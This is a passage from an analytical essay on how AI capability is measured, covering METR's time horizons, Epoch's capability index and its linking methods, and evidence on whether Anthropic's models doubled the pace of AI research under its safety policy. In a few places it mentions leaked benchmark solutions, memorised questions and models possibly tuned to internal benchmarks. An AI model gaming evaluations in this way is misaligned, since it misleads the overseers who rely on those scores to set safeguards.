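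A fixed cut-off lacks this protection. If horizons double every *D* months, an error of a factor *c* moves the date at which models cross the cut-off by *D* × log₂ *c* months. For a factor of 2.3 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 1.2 × 3.6, or about 4.3 months. A measured horizon of 8 hours could correspond to a true one of 3.5 hours or of 18. In the first case, the test shows models reaching the cut-off about 4.3 months too early, and in the second, about 4.3 months too late. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a 4.3-month delay could let a developer release one or two models without the safeguards they needed.

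The table below converts the smaller corrections into months in the same way. The first three rows use figures for the strongest models of early 2026, on the assumption that every model near the cut-off would change by as much.

| Change | Effect on the horizon | When models cross a fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting METR's modelling error | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.2 months later |
| Crediting Opus 4.6 with every task under 15 minutes | 12 hours to 9 hours | 1.5 months later |
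| Leaving out public tasks | 11h59m to 7h11m | 2.7 months later |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28–47% longer | 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | 4.3 months earlier or later |

An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead a developer looks. A 10% error adds or removes 0.36 months per doubling, so it would take about twelve doublings, a 4,000-fold increase in the horizon, to shift the date by 4.3 months. For a developer whose models are only a doubling or two below its cut-off, an error in the horizon's level matters much more than an error in its doubling time.

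The doubling rate changes little when the analysis is varied, but it hasn't been constant over time. Recent progress has been faster than METR's long-run estimate of one doubling every six or seven months, so a developer that had planned around that estimate would have had less time than it expected.

Errors also distort the rate unless they affect short and long tasks about equally. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The reanalysis could not test this without more data from METR. METR researcher Tom Cunningham raised a similar concern about the many long tasks that have no timings. If their estimated lengths are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in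 2025.

Such an error distorts a short trend more than a long one. METR's original tasks covered roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. If the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks but gradually drift until they are too long by a factor of 2.3 for the longest, 1.2 of the 13 doublings are false, and the true doubling time is about 10% longer than the measured one. But if the whole drift happens between 2 and 16 hours, 1.2 of the three doublings in that range are false, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 6 months. A claim that progress has recently accelerated rests on only a short stretch like this one, at the end of the scale where the human times are least certain. It needs support from other kinds of evidence, such as the confidential company information behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in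 October 2026* (2026).

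## Can results from different tests be put on one lasting scale?

Epoch AI's ECI uses AI models' scores on dozens of benchmarks to estimate both how capable the models are and how hard the benchmarks are. Unlike METR's time horizon, it doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. A scale of this kind ranks models well across generations, and a developer can set a fixed cut-off on it if they also state the margin of error. But its units are equal only because the statistical method assumes they are.

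### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Psychometricians developed item response theory partly to compare pupils who had sat different exams. If one pupil gets 60% on a hard exam and another gets 80% on an easy one, the percentages don't show who is better. Item response theory estimates the pupils' abilities and the exams' difficulties together, by finding the values that best fit all the results.

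The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question that a model can get partly right. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic function from the earlier examples. As before, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

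Models can be placed on one scale even if they don't all take the same benchmarks. Suppose every slope is 1. An old model takes an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model takes the medium one and a hard one. The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, which puts it level with that benchmark, and 12% on the medium one, which puts it 2 units below. The new model scores 88% on the medium benchmark, which puts it 2 units above, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit below. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, and the hard benchmark is 5 units above the easy one, although no model has taken both of those benchmarks.

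Estimating the slopes requires more overlap, because at least two models must have been tested on both benchmarks. If the two models' log-odds of success differ by 1 on the first benchmark and by 2 on the second, the second has twice the slope. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using the models' release dates, developers or training compute.

Test results can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fixes both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

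The ECI uses two models instead, and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixes two temperatures of water. To convert the paper's values approximately,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81).

GPT-4 had a capability score of 1.60 in the paper, which converts to 125 on Epoch's scale. In Epoch's September 2026 data, which includes many more models and benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 126.2.

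### How old values change

Most models' scores are less stable than GPT-4's. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it, as Epoch's *FAQ* explains. Epoch may also revisit the two anchor models. The table below compares scores from an earlier published fit of 147 models and 39 benchmarks with those Epoch used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Earlier fit | September 2026 | Change |
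|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150 | 150 | 0 |

If a developer had set a cut-off at 138, Kimi K2 would have been below it in the first fit and above it in the second, though the model had not changed.

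Some of these changes come from new rules as well as new data. The earlier fit listed the same model separately at different reasoning settings. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings and providers. The ECI therefore now reflects a model's best recorded performance, which tends to raise the scores of models that had more than one set of results.

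The rule also changed one of the anchors. The earlier fit assigned 150 to GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, whereas the current fit assigns it to GPT-5's combined best results at any setting. Suppose this widened the true gap between the two anchors by 5%. A model that would have scored 160 on the ECI would now score 130 + 30/1.05, or 158.6, and one that would have scored 170 would now score 168.1. The effect of any error in the gap grows with a model's distance beyond the anchors, and each new frontier model is further beyond GPT-5.

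New benchmarks cause a different problem. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because hardly any models did well on them yet. When nearly all scores are close to zero, it is hard to estimate how capable a model would have to be to score 50%. If a benchmark's difficulty is overestimated, the first model to do well on it will be overrated too. Later results correct both estimates, but a developer has to decide on safeguards before those results arrive.

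### Linking through shared tasks

Exam boards link two tests in two main ways. They can give both tests to the same people, so that any difference in the results reflects the tests. Or they can give the tests to different groups, include some of the same questions in both, and use those questions to work out how much the groups differ in ability. The ECI uses the first method, with AI models as the shared test-takers. A developer that replaces its suite of hacking challenges may no longer be able to run its old models, in which case it would need the second method.

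Suppose a developer has fitted a scale to its old suite, with all slopes equal to 1, and set its cut-off at capability 2. It then builds a new suite that includes three of the old tasks, and fits a separate scale to the results of new models. The second scale has its own zero, so the three shared tasks have different difficulty values on the two scales.

| Shared task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
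|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Second | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Third | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The average difference is 2.0, so the developer adds 2.0 to every value on the new scale to convert it to the old one. A model with a capability of 0.5 on the new scale has 2.5 on the old one, and the old cut-off of 2 becomes 0 on the new scale. The three differences vary slightly, which gives the link a standard error of about 0.15. That estimate of the error is very rough because it comes from only three shared tasks.

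Suppose the solution to the third task had leaked, making it 1.5 units easier for new models. Its difficulty on the new scale falls to −0.8, its difference rises to 3.8 and the average rises to 2.5. The calculation relies on the task's difficulty staying the same, so it overstates the new models' capability by 0.5 units. The developer can see that 3.8 is far from 1.9 and 1.8, and drop the task. But if all three solutions had leaked and each task had become 1.5 units easier, the differences would be as close together as before, and every new model would appear 1.5 units too capable.

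A developer that replaces its test suite every year has to repeat this linking each time. If each link has an independent random error of *s*, the error after *k* links is about *s*√*k*. With *s* = 0.15, this is 0.30 after four links and 0.45 after nine. But if every link has a systematic error of *b* in the same direction, for instance because shared tasks always leak over time, the errors add up to *kb*. With *b* = 0.15, that is 0.60 after four links and 1.35 after nine, enough to turn an expected score of 50% into 79%. Adding more shared tasks reduces the random error, but not the systematic error if all the tasks leak.

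Epoch's joint fit uses every overlap at once, so it doesn't depend on a single chain, but its values are less certain further from the anchors. The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty because Epoch fixes their values and measures every other model relative to them. In the September data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. It is about 18 points wide for LLaMA-7B, at 96. Distance isn't the only cause, since GPT-4 is within 4 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but its interval is 9.3 points wide.

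Two scales that use the same formula may not be comparable if too few results connect them. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for internal use with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public data to the internal benchmarks, so an internal score of 160 does not necessarily mean the same as a public score of 160.

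### The precedent in schools

Schools have a similar problem when they want to track a pupil's reading or mathematics from year to year. An eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same exam, so testers give overlapping questions to neighbouring year groups and use them to join the tests into one long scale. This is called vertical scaling. It is harder than linking two versions of the same exam because the tests differ in content as well as difficulty. Mathematics is mostly arithmetic at eight but includes algebra at fourteen, so the two ends of the scale may measure different skills.

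Lewis (2026), in the essay *General capability*, calls vertical scaling the closest human equivalent of the ECI. Depending on the scaling method, children's progress appears to speed up or slow down as they move through school, and there is little evidence to decide which is right.

Two scales can disagree without either containing a mistake. Suppose that, in log-odds, a typical pupil gains 1 unit a year at age 8 and 0.3 units a year at age 13. Progress on that scale slows with age. But some schools report results as grade equivalents, which count a typical pupil's progress in one school year as one unit, so typical progress is constant by definition.

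How the gap between pupils changes also depends on the scale. A pupil who is 0.6 log-odds units ahead of a typical classmate at both 8 and 13 is 0.6 years ahead in grade equivalents at 8 and two years ahead at 13. A gap that stays the same in log-odds therefore more than triples in grade equivalents. Both scales still put the pupils in the same order.

### Where the units come from

Lewis argues that all existing measures of AI capability have this problem. The ECI's units come from the assumed curve, and a different curve could fit the same results with different units. Rewriting the formula shows how much freedom there is. With a slope of 1,

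σ(*C* − *D*) = *e*^*C* / (*e*^*C* + *e*^*D*).

Now define a model's strength as *S* = *e*^*C* and a benchmark's resistance as *T* = *e*^*D*. The expected score is then *S* / (*S* + *T*). Three models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 have strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The steps between them are equal in *C*, but in *S* the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first. If models gain one unit of *C* every year, progress is steady in *C* and exponential in *S*. Both versions predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could ever favour one over the other. (The same is true with other slopes, if the formula raises *S* and *T* to the power α.)

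As with any rescaling that preserves order, a fixed cut-off is unaffected.

Even someone who prefers *C* has to assume that benchmark curves differ only in position and slope. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. Errors in a benchmark's problems can break this assumption. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers. If the highest possible score was 57%, a model that scored 45% had solved 79% of the solvable problems. Correcting for the errors raises its log-odds from −0.2 to +1.3. Epoch rescales scores for errors it knows about, but it can't correct for undiscovered ones.

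Lewis doesn't think the exact choice of curve matters much for the broad picture. Replacing every ECI value with the model's rank gives a similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. The more serious concern is that people design benchmarks to suit current models. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are unsaturated and widely used, among other things, and these tend to be the ones that separate current models. If most new benchmarks test programming, the index gives more weight to programming at its upper end, and models that are good at programming climb faster. Ho and colleagues found such differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

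Newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes. Lewis found that those released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ratio was about 2 without regularisation, a statistical technique that pulls extreme estimates towards a default. The formula is meant to adjust for slope, but the adjustment works only if the estimated slopes are right. If new benchmarks are really twice as steep as old ones but are estimated to be 1.5 times as steep, the estimated capability gain for a given rise in scores will be 2/1.5 times the true gain, which overstates recent progress by a third.

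Lewis suggests that this could account for some or all of the faster progress on the ECI since 2024. METR's time horizon could have the same flaw, because its longer tasks seem to separate models more sharply than its very short ones. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, and new benchmarks could be steeper for other reasons. Still, two measures can both show an acceleration because they share a distortion.

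Even if every benchmark had the same slope, the equal units would measure success on benchmark questions, as in the Rasch model, and not necessarily the ability to carry out an attack.

### What the evidence supports

Epoch describes its scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope should mean that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch also warns that a single score is meaningless on its own, and that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI scores.

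The best argument for this reading is that different measures show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. WeirdML showed none. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on the conditions WeirdML tests, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

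Lewis attributes the exception to WeirdML's shallow slope, which would make it less prone to the distortion. Both explanations fit, and one exception isn't enough to choose between them. The agreement among the other three is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they overlap. The ECI's 59 benchmarks now include METR's time horizons, FrontierMath and two other tests in the mathematics index.

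Agreement about the order of models is much easier to establish. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives its own capability scores from results on 30 benchmarks for AI agents. Its ranking of models has a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is fairly high, given that *Messier* includes office work, medicine and law, while the ECI has relied mainly on coding and mathematics. Some benchmarks are in both collections, so the two rankings aren't fully independent.

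A single ranking can be useful even if capability isn't one thing. Researchers looking for the underlying abilities of language models have found one, two or three, depending on the study. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to changes in the models being tested. This complicates a lasting scale, because the best single summary of models from 2023 may not be the best for models from 2026.

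The most direct test of the spacing between models comes from economics. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied how fast the price of AI had fallen for a given level of quality. To measure quality, Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, mostly using the same kind of formula as the ECI. Ten older benchmarks, each with results from before and after July 2024, linked the model generations. Zhu fixed the difficulties and slopes of these ten before fitting the rest of the scale, so any defect in them would affect the whole scale.

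Zhu then tested whether the linking benchmarks worked the same way for models released in different years. Of the nine that the test could cover, six did not, even after allowing for ability. Memorised questions would produce this pattern, though models of different years also differ in other ways. Comparing models released before and after each benchmark was published would have been a cleaner test, but it was impossible for seven of the ten because almost every model in the data was newer than the benchmark. Developers themselves had reported 40% of the scores on the linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

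When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks and refitted the scale, the order of the models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated price decline did. Taking the capability estimates at face value, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 59% a year with all ten linking benchmarks and by about 32% without the six. The average improvement in the models on sale was nearly the same on both scales. But the models were spaced differently, so a given capability gap between two models went with about half as large a price gap on the new scale.

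This is good evidence that near-perfect agreement in ranking guarantees little about distances. It doesn't prove that the ECI's distances are wrong, because Zhu tested a separate scale, though that scale was built largely from Epoch's data and has a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI's ranking. The size of the effect also depends on how the analysis handles uncertainty in the capability estimates. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the annual fall went from 40% to 29%, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

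### Putting a cut-off on the scale

A developer could use such a scale to set a cut-off, for example at an ECI of 160. In the September 2026 data, the first model with a central estimate above 160 was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, which had an estimate of 161.7 and a 90% interval of 159.0 to 164.9. A cautious developer might act as soon as the top of a model's interval reached 160. That would have happened seven weeks earlier, with GPT-5.4 Pro, whose interval was 156.1 to 161.2. A developer that waited for the whole interval to be above 160 would not have acted by September, because even the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, had a lower limit of 159.3.

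So the cut-off is usable, but the developer has to decide in advance which part of the interval counts, and that choice matters more than most disputes about the central estimate. The interval reflects only how much the estimate varies when Epoch resamples the data. It would not account for the error if most of the linking benchmarks had leaked, and it does not cover later changes to the rules, such as the switch to using each model's best setting.

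A general index is also a poor guide to any one danger. Only two of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking, so a model could get much better at hacking without its score rising much. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. A developer could use the ECI to decide when a model needs fuller testing, but it would have to apply the same method to a large set of hacking tasks to set a threshold for cyberattacks.

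The assumption of equal units starts to affect conclusions when researchers compare distances on a scale. *Frontier Lag* used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best available model. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The finding that most papers test weaker models depends only on the order of the scale and is very likely to hold after any refitting, but the figure of 1.3 depends on the units. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If a paper tested a model at 130 when the best available one was at 140.45, the same gap converted into hours of time horizon would be only about 0.3 times the distance between the two Claude models.

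## Can a threshold be set on the speed of progress?

Anthropic already has a threshold on the speed of AI progress, and declared in November 2026 that it had crossed it. A speed threshold requires more of a scale than a fixed cut-off does, because speed is distance divided by time, and distances on a capability scale depend on its units. It also requires a baseline period for comparison and, in Anthropic's version, a judgement about why progress sped up. Most of the disagreement over when Anthropic crossed the threshold is about the baseline and the cause, since those involved used much the same scale.

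### What the threshold requires

Version 3.4 of the policy gives two routes to the threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as a baseline. The baseline is the higher of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
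- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

A footnote explains doubling using the policy's example of an ordinary year in which compute and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

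The footnote therefore measures progress in logarithms, where log 81 is twice log 9. Plain multiples would make the threshold useless. A developer that started at 1 and grew ninefold every year would reach 9 and then 81, gaining 8 in the first year and 72 in the second, so each year would look nine times as fast as the one before even though the growth rate was constant.

### Why speed needs equal units

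Suppose a developer releases three models six months apart, with time horizons of 1, 2 and 8 hours. Its speed of progress doubled if measured in doublings of the time horizon (from one to two per six months), but rose sixfold if measured in hours added (from 1 to 6 per six months).

| Scale | Gain from 1 to 2 hours | Gain from 2 to 8 hours | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 6 | 6 times as fast |
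| Doublings | 1 | 2 | Twice as fast |
| Doublings, with each one above 2 hours counting half | 1 | 1 | No change |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, and on each of them only the last model passes a 4-hour cut-off. But the developer has crossed a threshold for doubled progress on only two of the scales. The third scale would describe these models better than ordinary doublings if there were a flat stretch above 2 hours, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found among METR's shorter tasks, so it is not necessarily contrived.

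As with doubling times, an error that affects the whole scale evenly cancels out in the ratio of two speeds, but an error that stretches only the upper part does not. Lewis described a possible distortion in the ECI that would overstate recent progress by a third. If a developer measured 1.9 times the baseline speed on a scale with that distortion, the true figure would be about 1.4.

The footnote's unit, effective compute, would avoid some of this, because a ninefold increase is defined the same way at every level. Anthropic's published measurements instead use points on the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. Gaining twice as many AECI points a year is a doubling in the footnote's sense only if each point corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute for weak and strong models.

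A ranking of models by capability is enough to compare how fast two companies progress. If one company takes a year to get from model A's level to model B's, and another takes six months, the second is twice as fast on any scale that keeps the models in order. Anthropic can't compare its own past and present speeds this way, because its new models are at levels that its old ones never reached. A slower rival that reached the same levels later could serve as a comparison, but only if it hadn't copied Anthropic's methods or used AI to do its own research.

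### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic began measuring the speed of its progress in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It plotted AECI scores against time, keeping only the models that advanced its frontier and each model's best configuration. It then fitted one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, repeating this with the breakpoint at each of the three previous models. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

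A simple calculation shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose all the earlier models are on a line that rises by *s* points a year, and the newest model is *J* points above that line. If the breakpoint is *T* years before the newest model, then

slope ratio = (*sT* + *J*) / (*sT*) = 1 + *J* / (*sT*).

Anthropic later estimated the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. With those figures, the recent rate of progress is 3.6 times the earlier rate if the recent period lasts two months, 2.3 times if it lasts four, and 1.4 times if it lasts a year. Whether progress appears to have doubled therefore depends on when the "recent" period begins, even though the model and its score stay the same.

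Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the scale using only the data available at each past release date, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so its score depended on the few that remained.

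Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, mainly because of what had caused the speedup. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic released its next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, to the public as Claude Fable 5. It scored 161.3 on the AECI, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic noted in the system card that both models were above the old trend by about the same amount. If AI had started to speed up research in a way that fed into each new model, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend than its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued after a single upward step.

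The argument is sound, but one extra model is weak evidence for it. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 extends about 4 points in each direction. If the rate of progress had doubled from 13.6 points a year, the extra gain would have taken three and a half months to reach 4 points. After two months, it would have been only 2.3 points, which is easy to miss.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two other explanations for the step. Mythos Preview may have belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus series, in which case its training compute was above trend and the step could be temporary. Anthropic may also have optimised its models more heavily for its own internal benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 fits the first explanation, because it came out after Mythos Preview but was only about 1 point above the old line.

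The single-step account became harder to defend as more data arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and that a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks someone looking only at released models could still have seen one step with no change in speed afterwards. Data from the internal models ruled that out, so an outsider with every public score might have got the answer wrong.

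### METR's assessment

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

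METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The table below gives the results that Bot Mutiny reports.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same measure, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
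| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The second row shows how much the result depends on the scale. At 1.1 Anthropic would have barely sped up, and at 2.9 it would have crossed the threshold easily. The 95% interval in the first row doesn't include all of this uncertainty, since 1.1 is well below its lower end.

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It's unclear which figure counts under Anthropic's policy, which refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whose, although the system cards apply the test to Anthropic's own models. If a company's progress becomes twice as fast while the rest of the field speeds up less, the company has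 crossed a threshold for its own progress but perhaps not one for AI as a whole.

All these estimates cover well-specified tasks, where a computer or a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Lorica points out that the findings may not extend to more complex work (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

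METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR may have had good grounds for its figure of about 2, but outsiders can check only the evidence based on the AECI, which is the most sensitive to the choice of scale.

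### Was the threshold crossed, and when?

Anthropic had first reported a result close to the threshold in August. The public version of its risk report said that AI was making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

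METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day, Cotra's personal post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic's own declaration followed on 10 November.

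The choice of scale explains little of this disagreement. Anthropic, METR and Cotra all referred to the AECI, and their central estimates were all close to 2. Such a scale is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If the AECI is badly distorted at the top, all three estimates are off in the same direction. The scale matters more to someone who doubts the whole exercise, because some of METR's alternative analyses show hardly any acceleration.

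#### The baseline

METR compared recent progress with the average over about nineteen months. The policy uses a higher baseline, the fastest extended progress made without much help from AI. Suppose progress averaged 13.6 points a year but reached 16 during the best run of three model generations. Progress at 1.9 times the average would be 25.8 points a year, only 1.6 times the best run. If AI was already contributing in 2025, though, the baseline is too high. Compared with an AI-free rate of 12 points a year, 25.8 would be 2.2 times as fast. Cotra described the comparison more loosely, as one with the previous twelve months.

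The baseline, and therefore the speed required to cross the threshold, also depends on what caused earlier changes in speed. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and in August Anthropic was fairly confident that such factors explained the speed-up that year. The policy counts a fast spell that lasted three generations as part of the baseline if people produced it, so Anthropic would have to double that faster rate to cross the threshold. If AI produced the spell, it counts towards the doubling.

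Estimating how much AI speeds up progress will get harder. AI is now part of nearly all of Anthropic's research, so the company can no longer observe how fast it would progress without AI. It can only extrapolate from a period that ended in 2025 or earlier, when models were much weaker than the ones it has to judge.

#### The cause

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing the faster progress to AI. It had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made their advances without much help from the models of the time. Several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution also turned out to be exaggerated. In some of these cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't publish the details of the interviews, which were its most direct evidence.

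Another of its reasons was that Mythos Preview's scores reflect the research that went into building it, and any AI help with that research came from older models. Any effect Mythos Preview has on the speed of research will show only in its successors' scores.

The fourth was that employees' productivity had not risen enough. Technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic calculated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, which implies about 40 times, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale.

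Cotra's calculation gives a much lower requirement. Like Anthropic's footnote, it assumes that gains from better algorithms and more training compute multiply together. With the footnote's numbers, compute still triples in a year, so a developer would need to make its algorithms 27 times as efficient for a combined 81-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra herself estimates that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast.

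Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to grow fourfold to double the speed and ninefold to triple it. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a developer needs more and more labour to maintain the faster pace. Cotra allows for this by raising the requirement to about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report that the actual gain from its internal models is about 12 times. That would be enough by Cotra's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's April estimate.

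Neither side has a reliable figure for the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Mythos Preview was very unlikely to have been as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Staff who answer such surveys may be thinking of only part of their work. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If code quality has not changed, all the economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions. Even if Kwa is right, researchers' output is an input to progress, and Anthropic warns in its footnote that doubling inputs need not double the rate of progress.

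METR's tentative view is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Whether 80% is enough depends on how one reads the policy. If progress is running at 1.9 times the baseline, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI's share of it is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the speed to only 1.72 times the baseline, which falls short of the test in Anthropic's system cards, a twofold acceleration *attributable* to AI. Under the easier test in Version 3.4, total progress must have doubled and AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it. An 80% share is ample for this, so the only question is whether 1.9 is near enough to 2.

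#### Observed or expected

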